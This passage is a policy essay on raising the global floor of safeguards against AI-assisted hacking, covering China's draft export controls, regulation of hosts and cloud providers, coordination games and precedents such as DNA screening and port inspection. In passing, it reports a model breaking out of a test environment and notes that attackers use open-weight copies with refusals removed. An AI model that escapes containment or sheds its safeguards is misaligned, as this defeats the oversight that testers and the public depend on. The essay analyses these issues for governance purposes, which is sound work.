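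Illinois's SB 315 is another state measure, but no state can easily enforce its rules against a foreign company that does no business there. The White House Accord is not legally binding, even on its signatories, which include Meta and xAI. It could raise the minimum safeguards on a task that only American models can do, if it led the least strict signatory to tighten its own. It does not cover DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai.

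Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, mainly to protect official data. These bans probably do little to prevent someone from using DeepSeek to attack a hospital, because employees who obey them were unlikely to do that anyway.

The federal government has shown that it can act quickly on a hosted model. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on national security grounds, and that the restrictions were later lifted. This pressure was on one of the strictest developers, and it could keep dangerous help from a foreign misuser only where no more permissive model could do the same task.

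### China's draft export rules

China has the most direct power over the minimum safeguards against AI-assisted hacking, because its companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Its leaders have wanted those models to spread. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China (2026). He warned about risks in the same speech.

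On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, a proposal to add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. China already uses the catalogue as a tool of trade policy. *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), includes battery-making technologies that China added in July 2025.

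Of the 40 proposed additions, 23 concern AI. The government would prohibit exports of six of these and require a licence for the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*. The prohibited items include AI that generates malicious code or rewrites it to avoid detection, if the technology meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by the American law firm Akin, lists AI that helps find software flaws among the items needing a licence. The draft's biomedicine section would also prohibit exports of techniques for genetically modifying pathogens to give them new functions.

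Companies would also need a licence to export the weights, source code or other core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

1. Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. It ranks in the world's top ten on a recognised measure.

No Chinese model released by 20 October meets the first condition. ChinaTalk counts only four that meet the second, including Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. GLM-5.3, with 753 billion parameters, meets neither condition. It might meet the third, but the draft doesn't name a ranking body, and rankings often disagree. The ranking measures include safety and training efficiency as well as performance, so a company could conceivably need a licence because its model is one of the ten safest.

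Even if a model needs a licence, a developer that intends to publish it could probably get one easily. The ministry plans to grant licences automatically for open-source releases, among other cases. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), an opinion article in a state newspaper, describes this as "immediate approval upon filing". The controls no longer apply to a technology once it is in the public domain.

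| What a Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Exports AI for generating malicious code that meets the thresholds | Prohibited |
| Publishes the weights of a model that meets one of the three conditions | Licence needed, probably automatic |
| Runs such a model on its own servers abroad | Licence needed, possibly automatic |
| Offers such a model to foreigners through an app or API | Outside the controls |
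| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

The prohibition would raise the floor most if it covered general models with strong hacking skills, but it is uncertain whether it would. A specialised hacking framework such as ARTEX fits the description of malicious-code technology better than a general model does, and the ministry says that companies could still export the vast majority of AI technologies freely. Officials may therefore put a model like GLM-5.3 under the lighter rule for AI that finds software flaws. Its developer could then publish it with an automatic licence, leaving the floor unchanged.

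If officials did read the prohibition broadly, it could stop a developer from releasing a prohibited technology, because the automatic licences cover only restricted technologies. But the exemption for public technology appears to cover prohibited items too, so the ban would do nothing about copies after the first release.

Export controls leave a larger gap for hosted services. The hacker in Zhuhai used DeepSeek's own service from inside China, so no technology crossed the border and the controls would not have applied. They also would not cover a foreign criminal using the same service, because the ministry does not regard API access as an export of the model. Small models may be exempt too. The draft excludes "lightweight" versions that run on a user's own device, but the ministry has not defined these in detail, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The definition matters because small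 models can help attackers. GLM-5.3-Flash, for example, built an exploit for about $20.

These gaps make more sense if the draft is partly about trade. ChinaTalk interprets the controls on frontier models and chip design mainly as protecting intellectual property, and those on cyber capabilities mainly as protecting state security. Charles Li of TeamT5, which tracks hacking in the Asia-Pacific region, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees its models' hacking abilities as "strategic assets". A government that wants to keep a model at home can let foreigners use it through an API without giving away the design, but to prevent misuse it would have to limit the API too.

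### What is in force

Most of these controls are still only proposed. The public comment period ended on 15 November, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls*, still described them as proposed amendments on 3 December.

One part took effect immediately, and since 16 October companies have had to register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any technology on the list. Exports already under way must be registered too. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this interim registration in earlier revisions of the catalogue. The form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases. Officials can therefore learn of a release in advance and object informally before any ban exists.

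They do not seem to have objected to every release. On 22 October, six days after the draft appeared, state media reported that DeepSeek and the Chinese developer MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to the technology site IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

The draft may have encouraged some releases. ChinaTalk notes that companies have a reason to publish large models before the final version arrives, because technology that is already public would be exempt. If a government announces a future limit but exempts earlier releases, the protection from other developers' refusals can weaken sooner than it otherwise would have.

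In early November, China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers. An official said the country intended to build security measures into the development process. If the standards became compulsory and covered harmful capabilities, they could bind a Chinese developer before it released anything, whether it planned to publish the weights or sell access at home, which an export rule cannot do. But the agency's announcement does not establish what the standards will require or how they will be enforced.

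### Whether the draft changed Chinese models

Several Chinese developers became more cautious in the weeks after the draft. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights.

The timing is consistent with government influence. A company that expects a ban on exporting attack-capable AI has a good reason to make its next model worse at attacking. Registration gives it another reason, because it must now tell the ministry what it plans to export. Moonshot had published a model well above the 2-trillion-parameter threshold, so it could expect officials to take an interest in the successor.

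But the order of events does not prove that the draft caused the change. Chinese companies were already under pressure over misuse. Z.ai had delayed the GLM-5.3 weights for safety work in August, two months before the draft. Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, and CrowdStrike published its account of Vapor Panda's attacks with DeepSeek at the end of October. In November, Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm". That risk is reason enough to change a model without any new law.

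The evidence that the draft influenced developers is weakest for Alibaba. Its government had offered to make open-source releases easy, so the draft gave Alibaba little legal reason to withhold the weights of its new flagship. Alibaba had also kept earlier flagships such as Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed. Publishing a model lets other companies sell access to it, and a developer with an expensive new flagship may want that revenue for itself. The draft plausibly contributed to the decisions about Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, since both companies changed the abilities it singles out.

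The companies' records of when they decided to reduce those abilities would be better evidence. A decision made in September could not have been a response to an October draft, although officials may have consulted the companies earlier. The ministry says it sought the views of major companies before publishing the proposal. It would also be informative if developers restored the missing functions after the final rules turned out milder than expected.

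The size of the reduction is also unknown. Ding and Anderson cite no test scores for Hy4 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. A developer might have left hacking material out of the training data, trained the model to refuse more requests, or both, and these measures differ greatly in how well they hold up after someone downloads the model. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing hacking material from training was a good balance of cost and effectiveness but "not perfect".

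Even large reductions would not restore protection against anything GLM-5.3 can already do. They could preserve protection against harder tasks, such as the long intrusions that GPT-6 Astra completes and GLM-5.3 mostly does not. To do so, every Chinese developer close to the frontier would have to show restraint through several generations of models. One company that published a fully capable model would undo the others' restraint, so a binding rule would be worth more than temporary voluntary caution.

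### Rules for the companies in between

Governments can also regulate the companies that provide models to users, such as model-hosting sites and cloud providers. A country may be able to enforce its laws against these companies even when it can't do so against the developer. Hugging Face and Amazon have much more to lose from breaking American or European law than an anonymous person who uploads an altered copy of GLM-5.3.

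A rule could require hosting sites to remove models that have been altered so they no longer refuse requests. This would deter some casual misusers, but a skilled person could make another altered copy, and people could share existing copies directly or through other sites. The rule would also apply to versions that people use for fiction or security research, unless the site verified its users.

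Cloud providers have more leverage over the largest models, because few people own the hardware to run them. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.3's weights take up about 753 gigabytes. Storing them in memory would require ten data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each, and running the model would require more. Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter would reduce this to five chips, which is still far more memory than an ordinary computer has. Most people who want to run such a model must therefore rent machines or use a hosted service.

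A government could require cloud companies to check the identity of customers who rent that much hardware. It could also require companies that sell access to an open-weight model to screen requests, as developers of hosted models do. Screening would restore some of the protection lost when a developer publishes weights. Identity checks would do less to prevent harm directly, because a company that rents out bare machines does not normally see what its customers ask a model, but they would create a record that investigators could use afterwards.

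Both rules depend on other countries adopting similar ones. A customer whom an American provider turns away can rent from a provider elsewhere, so misusers could look for the least strict host as well as the least strict developer. The rules also don't reach smaller models. Meta's Muse Spark Open runs on two desktop computers, and models will probably need less hardware for a given ability as developers improve them.

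### The case against a higher floor

Many companies think governments should not restrict open weights. In the July 2026 letter, more than 70 of them argued that open models "broaden defensive capability, increase transparency, and allow vulnerabilities to be discovered and remediated".

Z.ai's argument for small security teams also applies here. A large bank can apply for vetted access to Mythos and wait for an answer, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may lack the time and standing to qualify. A law that stopped companies from publishing strong hacking models would make these volunteers depend on a few developers' approval.

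There is also the political objection that if only a handful of companies can offer the most capable models, they and their governments decide who gets to use them. The June request to Anthropic shows that this is a practical concern. A foreign hospital that relied on Fable 5 for its defence could have lost access because of its staff's nationality, which could not have happened with GLM-5.2.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter within days. CBS News reports that he disputed the claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, writing that it seemed "at least as likely to me that the opposite will be true". Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in the dispute, as do many of the letter's signatories. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips people use to run open-weight models.

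A better reply is that openness gives attackers and defenders the same tool, but their tasks differ. An attacker needs one flaw that works, while a defender has to repair many and, as Epoch AI's Firefox test showed, get the repairs to users before anyone exploits them. An open release may therefore help attackers more in the first months, even if defenders gain more over several years. Which side gains more overall depends on the task, and the letter's argument is too general to settle this for hacking, let alone for biological weapons.

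The two sides are also closer than they appear. The letter's signatories oppose prohibition but acknowledge the risks. Anthropic has called for governments to independently test sufficiently capable models, including successors to GLM-5.3, and for developers to put safeguards around models with advanced cyber capabilities. A government could require testing before release without a general ban on open weights. It could let developers publish any model that adds no dangerous ability beyond those already in circulation, and delay only the ones that do.

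Under such a rule, defenders could keep running GLM-5.3 and weaker models on their own machines. The rule would harm those who needed the next model and could not get into a vetted programme in time. A law that delayed open releases could reduce this harm by requiring developers of restricted models to admit small defenders quickly, with a right of appeal and no exclusion by nationality alone. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme only after Hugging Face had finished the work with GLM-5.2, so the deadline for admission would have to be in hours or days.

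## Whether countries can agree on minimum safeguards

National laws are hard to enforce against developers abroad, so minimum safeguards that bind every developer would require an agreement between governments, mainly those of the United States and China. Such an agreement will last only if each government expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it.

### The minimum-effort game

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, studied a problem of this kind with paid volunteers. In groups of 14 to 16, each person picked a whole number from 1 to 7, which stood for effort, without discussing it with the others. After each round the players learned the lowest number anyone had picked. A player's payoff in dollars was

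payoff = 0.60 + 0.20 × m − 0.10 × e

where m is the lowest number in the group and e is the player's own number. If everyone picks 7, each player gets $1.30. If everyone picks 1, each gets $0.70. A player who picks 7 when somebody else picks 1 gets only $0.10.

The game turns Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule into an experiment. If e is the strictness of one developer's safeguards, m is roughly the floor.

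Once everyone has picked 7, no player gains by changing their number alone. Dropping to 6 saves a player 10 cents but loses them 20 by lowering the minimum. Nobody gains by changing alone when everyone has picked any other number either, so the game has seven stable outcomes. Every player prefers the one at 7.

From the fourth round on, the minimum in every large group was nevertheless 1. In the first round, about a third of the players had picked 7 and almost nobody had picked 1, but one cautious player was enough to pull the minimum down, and the others then lowered their own numbers. When the researchers removed the cost of picking a high number, nearly everyone moved up to 7, and when they restored it, the groups fell back to 1. Most pairs who stayed together, however, settled on 7.

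*An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) attributes these patterns to strategic uncertainty, meaning that players do not know what the others will do. This problem is much worse in a large group. Suppose a player thinks that each of the others will pick 7 with probability q, and otherwise 1. Picking 7 is then better than picking 1 only if the chance that all the others pick 7 is above one half. In a pair, q has to be above 50%. In a group of 15, there are 14 others, so q¹⁴ has to be above one half, which means q has to be above about 95%.

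Unlike governments, the players also couldn't talk to each other. In later experiments, groups often did better when they could communicate or when a high minimum paid more. If AI safety were a minimum-effort game, an agreement could work largely by reassuring each government that the others would keep their promises, since it would then want to keep its own.

### When being permissive pays

Reassurance is not enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, even though all of them would be better off if nobody defected. A small change makes the minimum-effort game a prisoner's dilemma. If players also take customers from each other, a player might gain 15 cents for every step below the number the others have picked and lose 15 cents for every step above it.

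| Your choice | Original game, all others pick 7 | Original game, all others pick 1 | With competition, all others pick 7 | With competition, all others pick 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.10 | $1.30 | −$0.80 |
| 1 | $0.70 | $0.70 | $1.60 | $0.70 |

In the original game, a player who expects the others to pick 7 should pick 7 too. In the version with competition, that player makes 30 cents more by dropping to 1. An agreement to pick 7 would then need a penalty of more than 5 cents for each step down, or somebody would break it even if they trusted everyone else to keep it.

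AI developers are probably closer to the second game. A permissive developer can win customers whose legitimate requests stricter models refuse, and it can release models sooner and spend less on testing. Most of the harm from misuse falls on people who have no dealings with the company. Lawsuits and bad publicity discourage permissiveness, but evidently not enough to make developers equally strict.

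Governments bear more of the harm, because attackers can use a country's own models against it. A criminal can use GLM-5.3 to attack a Chinese hospital as easily as an American one. Espionage also gives a government little reason to favour public release. Chinese state hackers would benefit from a capable model that China kept private, and publishing it would give the same help to criminals and China's rivals.

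But a government also gains when the world adopts its companies' models. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. China could lose some of that influence if its releases were more strictly limited. The United States would lose less under the same rule because its strongest models are already closed. Neither version of the game includes this difference.

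The balance also depends on the task. No government has an obvious interest in strangers getting help with a pathogen, and an epidemic could reach any country, so biological weapons fit the original game fairly closely. Agreeing on hacking is harder, because attackers need the same skills that Chinese and American companies sell to software engineers. Governments could plausibly agree on biology first, even though the evidence that permissive models are dangerous is much stronger for hacking.

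### The Seoul commitments

The broadest international promise so far came from companies. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the UK and South Korean governments announced that 16 developers had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Electronic Specifier's *Tech companies agree safety commitments on development of AI* lists the developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, xAI and one Chinese company, Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

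According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, the 16 companies promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, set thresholds for unacceptable risk and explain how they would stay within them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't reduce its risks enough. Each company was to publish a framework with the details before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

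Each company could also choose its own thresholds. Tech Monitor noted at the time that the signatories had not agreed on a common, precise definition. A company that set a lenient threshold could therefore keep its promise and still be the most permissive developer. Mistral and xAI both signed, and their models have since been among the easiest to misuse in published tests.

On the last day of the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the EU said they aimed to develop shared risk thresholds in time for the French summit, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. The United States and Britain were among them, but China was not. The French summit ended without agreed thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its closing declaration.

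Zhipu (Z.ai) does not appear to have published its framework, either by the deadline or since. It later released GLM-5.3, and without a published threshold, outsiders cannot judge whether that release broke the promise it made in Seoul.

DeepSeek was not among the original 16 signatories. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, including Nvidia and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI, but apparently not DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba. DeepSeek's absence from the Seoul list does not mean that it rejects all such promises, because in December 2024 it and Zhipu signed a separate set of safety commitments, also voluntary, organised by a Chinese industry body.

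### Tests that governments run together

Some governments have begun to test models jointly. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and UK AISI and CAISI published their shared assessment of its hacking ability only a week later, on 23 July. A result from two institutes is harder to dismiss as one government's propaganda.

The test of Kimi K3 still came a week too late to affect the model's release. It could warn defenders about what the model could do, but neither institute could have held the model back if the test had found something alarming. Both institutes also belong to allied governments, and Moonshot answers to neither. A network of about ten countries' AI safety institutes has run several joint exercises since late 2024, aimed at getting the same results from the same tests, but China is not a member.

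### The dialogue between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments held an earlier round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, relaying Chinese state radio, reported that they discussed technological risks and global governance, and that China objected to American restrictions on its AI sector. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but little else followed.

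Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he wanted it to produce a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. This goal made sense for hosted models, since Anthropic had recently withheld Mythos Preview. Achieving it for open-weight models would require a large change in Chinese practice.

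The first exchange took place in September, during trade talks in the United States. China's commerce ministry confirmed it, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Washington days later, and the White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that the two countries would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

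An incident channel can stop a government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack, and it may help limit the damage, but it doesn't make any model harder to misuse. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that to prepare for one, each country would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or an AI-enabled intrusion, and who would be the contact on each side.

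Bessent went further on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the part of the dialogue that could eventually affect minimum safeguards. If American and Chinese officials used similar tests before release, they could at least agree on which models were dangerous, although either government could still allow a dangerous one to be released.

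Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody announced what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. Supporting joint guardrails was a change of position for Trump, who had long argued that regulation would help China win, but he had not entirely abandoned that view. At the same summit, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

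The most specific result from Shenzhen was the leaders' agreement, reported by Bessent, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement also doesn't affect what members of the public can download.

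In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A lead can help defenders, but it doesn't make the Chinese models harder to misuse.

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed the next exchange for 27 November. It is unclear whether it took place, and officials may well have met quietly or postponed it. Neither government appears to have announced a result by 4 December, when a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman warned Washington against a "technological iron curtain" of export controls.

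Specialists have low expectations of an agreement. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be near the limit of what relations between America and China allowed. He said China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, so it is reluctant to accept limits that might keep it behind.

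Countries have raised minimum standards across borders before, sometimes without a treaty between rivals. DNA orders, banking and shipping are useful comparisons because each had an equivalent of the most permissive AI developer.

### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from companies that make it. Someone could order pieces of a dangerous virus the same way, so many of these companies screen every order. Software compares the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and staff look into the customer if it finds a match. In 2009, several large companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common screening protocol and say they account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

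The other 20% is the equivalent of a permissive developer. Screening DNA orders costs money, and it has been voluntary for most of its history. The United States issued guidance in 2010, and in 2024 it moved to require federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. The following year, a new administration ordered a rewrite of that requirement before it had much effect. Regulating buyers was a good idea because it could also influence foreign companies that wanted American customers.

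The companies that do screen orders have also failed to catch disguised ones. In a test described in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 providers, and 36 sent the DNA. A common protocol had therefore not produced a high barrier, even among companies in the consortium.

Screening DNA orders resembles the safeguards on a hosted model because in both cases the company sees every request and can improve its checks at any time. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. The software's makers had prepared a patch, and companies that installed it could screen every later order more effectively.

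An open-weight model resembles a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that lets a laboratory make its own DNA. DNA companies no longer see the laboratory's orders, so any screening has to be built into the machine. Governments can track the machines and their chemical supplies, but a model file is harder to track because anybody can copy it and it needs no supplies except computing power.

### Listing countries with weak financial controls

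Money launderers look for the country with the weakest controls, much as people who want to misuse AI look for the most permissive model. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989, sets standards for banks and governments. Officials from other countries visit each member to assess its laws and whether they work in practice. FATF then publishes a "grey list" of countries that have promised to fix serious weaknesses and a "black list" of those it considers most dangerous.

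FATF cannot fine anyone. Its lists work because banks elsewhere question a listed country's business more closely and sometimes refuse it. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. Listing can therefore make lax rules a net loss for a small state that had profited from them, which is the kind of penalty needed to solve a prisoner's dilemma.

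FATF's lists have clearly led countries to change their laws. FATF named 23 countries and territories as uncooperative in 2000 and 2001, and had removed all of them by 2006 after they made reforms. By its own count, the share of assessed countries with satisfactory laws rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. It found much less improvement in how well those laws worked, and money laundering remains common. An AI agreement could have the same problem if compliance depended on whether developers had a safety framework and not on whether their models were hard to misuse.

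FATF also has trouble listing powerful countries. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not put Russia on either list, despite Ukraine's repeated requests. The most permissive developers of capable models are in the United States and China, and a body in which both had influence would have at least as much trouble listing either country.

The AI counterparts of the banks are cloud providers and model-hosting sites, which could refuse to carry models from a developer that failed an agreed test. A company such as Z.ai would lose customers if they did. But unlike a bank, which has a chance to stop every payment, a hosting site can stop only the downloads that pass through it.

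### Inspecting foreign ships

Under maritime law, a ship has to meet the standards of the country where its owner registers it. Owners can choose almost any country, and some countries have attracted them with low fees and little supervision. In 1978 the tanker *Amoco Cadiz*, registered in Liberia, broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, 14 European maritime authorities agreed in Paris to inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain unsafe ones until their owners repaired them.

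Port inspections solved much of the problem of lax ship registries without those registries' consent. International conventions on ship safety let port officials apply the same standards to ships from countries that never signed, so registering in one of those countries doesn't exempt a ship. The Paris group publishes white, grey and black lists of registries based on how often its inspectors detain their ships. Ships from badly rated registries face more inspections, and ports can refuse them entry after repeated detentions. Other regions have copied the system.

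The share of ship inspections that ended in detention fell from over 9% in 2000 to about 4% in 2024. Inspectors now concentrate on the ships that look riskiest, so the real improvement may be larger. But they cannot inspect or detain a ship that avoids participating ports. Many of the old tankers that carry Russian oil under sanctions avoid them, and some have changed registries several times.

The ship case is probably the most encouraging for AI, because a group of countries with valuable markets raised standards for everyone who wanted to trade with them. The EU's AI Act works on a similar principle. Regulators have many chances to act on a hosted service, because it needs continued access to the EU for as long as it wants European customers, but they have fewer with an open-weight model, which only has to be downloaded there once.

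| Arrangement | Who makes the check | Cost of staying out | When the check happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Companies that make DNA | Usually small | At every order |
| FATF lists | Banks in other countries | Slower and dearer access to finance | At every payment |
| Port inspection | Officials in the port | Detention, then loss of entry | Repeatedly over a ship's life |
| Open-weight release | The developer, if anyone | So far, little or none | Once, before publication |

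All three precedents started badly and improved over years or decades. The slow start was tolerable because a missed order, payment or inspection affected only one transaction or voyage, and the next check was another chance to catch a problem. A mistake in releasing open weights can't be corrected this way, because copies stay in circulation. An agreement modelled on any of these arrangements would need its most important checks to happen before the developer publishes the weights.

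### What an agreement would need

The number of participants matters most, as the calculation for pairs and large groups suggests. An agreement, like a law, has to cover only the developers able to build a model that can do the task in question. It is too late for an agreement to control browser exploits, but only a few American companies are known to have models that can complete long intrusions, and only a few Chinese laboratories seem close enough to follow soon. More developers will be able to build such models as training gets cheaper, so each capability is easiest to control when it is new.

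If the US and Chinese governments could each commit their own companies to minimum safeguards, negotiations would be much closer to a two-party problem than one among many developers. Neither government can fully do this now. The White House accord is not legally binding, and China's draft export ban may not cover general models. Even if they could, neither would control the French developer Mistral.

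The participants would also have to trust each other's tests. Once an open-weight model is released, any government can download it and run its own tests. Testing it before release would require the developer to let outsiders examine a valuable secret, and a Chinese company is unlikely to give unreleased weights to an American agency, or an American company to a Chinese one. Each government could instead test its own developers' models, using tasks and settings that both have agreed. The developer could record a cryptographic hash of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. After release, the other government could use the hash to confirm that the published model was the one tested, and then repeat the tests.

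Test settings deserve more attention than diplomats may want to give them, since poor settings can make results misleading, as in Japan's first test of GLM-5.3. A government that wanted its own company's model to pass could choose poor settings and still report the score truthfully. The tests would also have to cover versions of the models with the refusals removed, since attackers will use those. Both governments would have to accept some risk in sharing the tests, because a good test of hacking ability contains working examples of the attacks it is meant to prevent.

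It is harder to find a penalty for staying out that would work between two powers of this size. One possible penalty is loss of market access. A group of countries could bar hosting companies and cloud providers from offering any model that had skipped the agreed tests, wherever it came from, much as ports apply the same rules to ships from countries outside the conventions. Most companies that use AI would obey, so the developer of an untested model would lose paying customers, even though criminals could still get the model file.

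Restricting chips puts stronger pressure on China but is less suited to securing safeguards. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The limits have slowed some Chinese models, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. But a penalty encourages compliance only if complying removes it, and Washington has not offered to relax the limits in return for safer releases. Bessent presents them as part of keeping the American lead. The pressure is also weakening, as Alibaba says it is training its next flagship model on its own chips and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's.

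Rewarding countries for accepting a delay in open releases might work better than penalising them for refusing. China and many smaller countries value open models partly because nobody can cut off their access. If American developers guaranteed foreign hospitals and software maintainers access to restricted models for defence, those countries would lose less by accepting the delay. The guarantee would have to hold during a political dispute, and few governments would take that on trust after the Commerce Department asked Anthropic in June to bar foreign nationals from its best models.

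An agreement that meets all the other conditions may still come too late. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open-weight models still trail the leading models by four to seven months, one could match at least some of Astra's hacking skills between January and April 2027, though the lag for long intrusions may be longer. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start their dialogue, and its second exchange was due at the end of November. That interval of about six months is about as long as a new capability has recently taken to reach a model that anyone can download.
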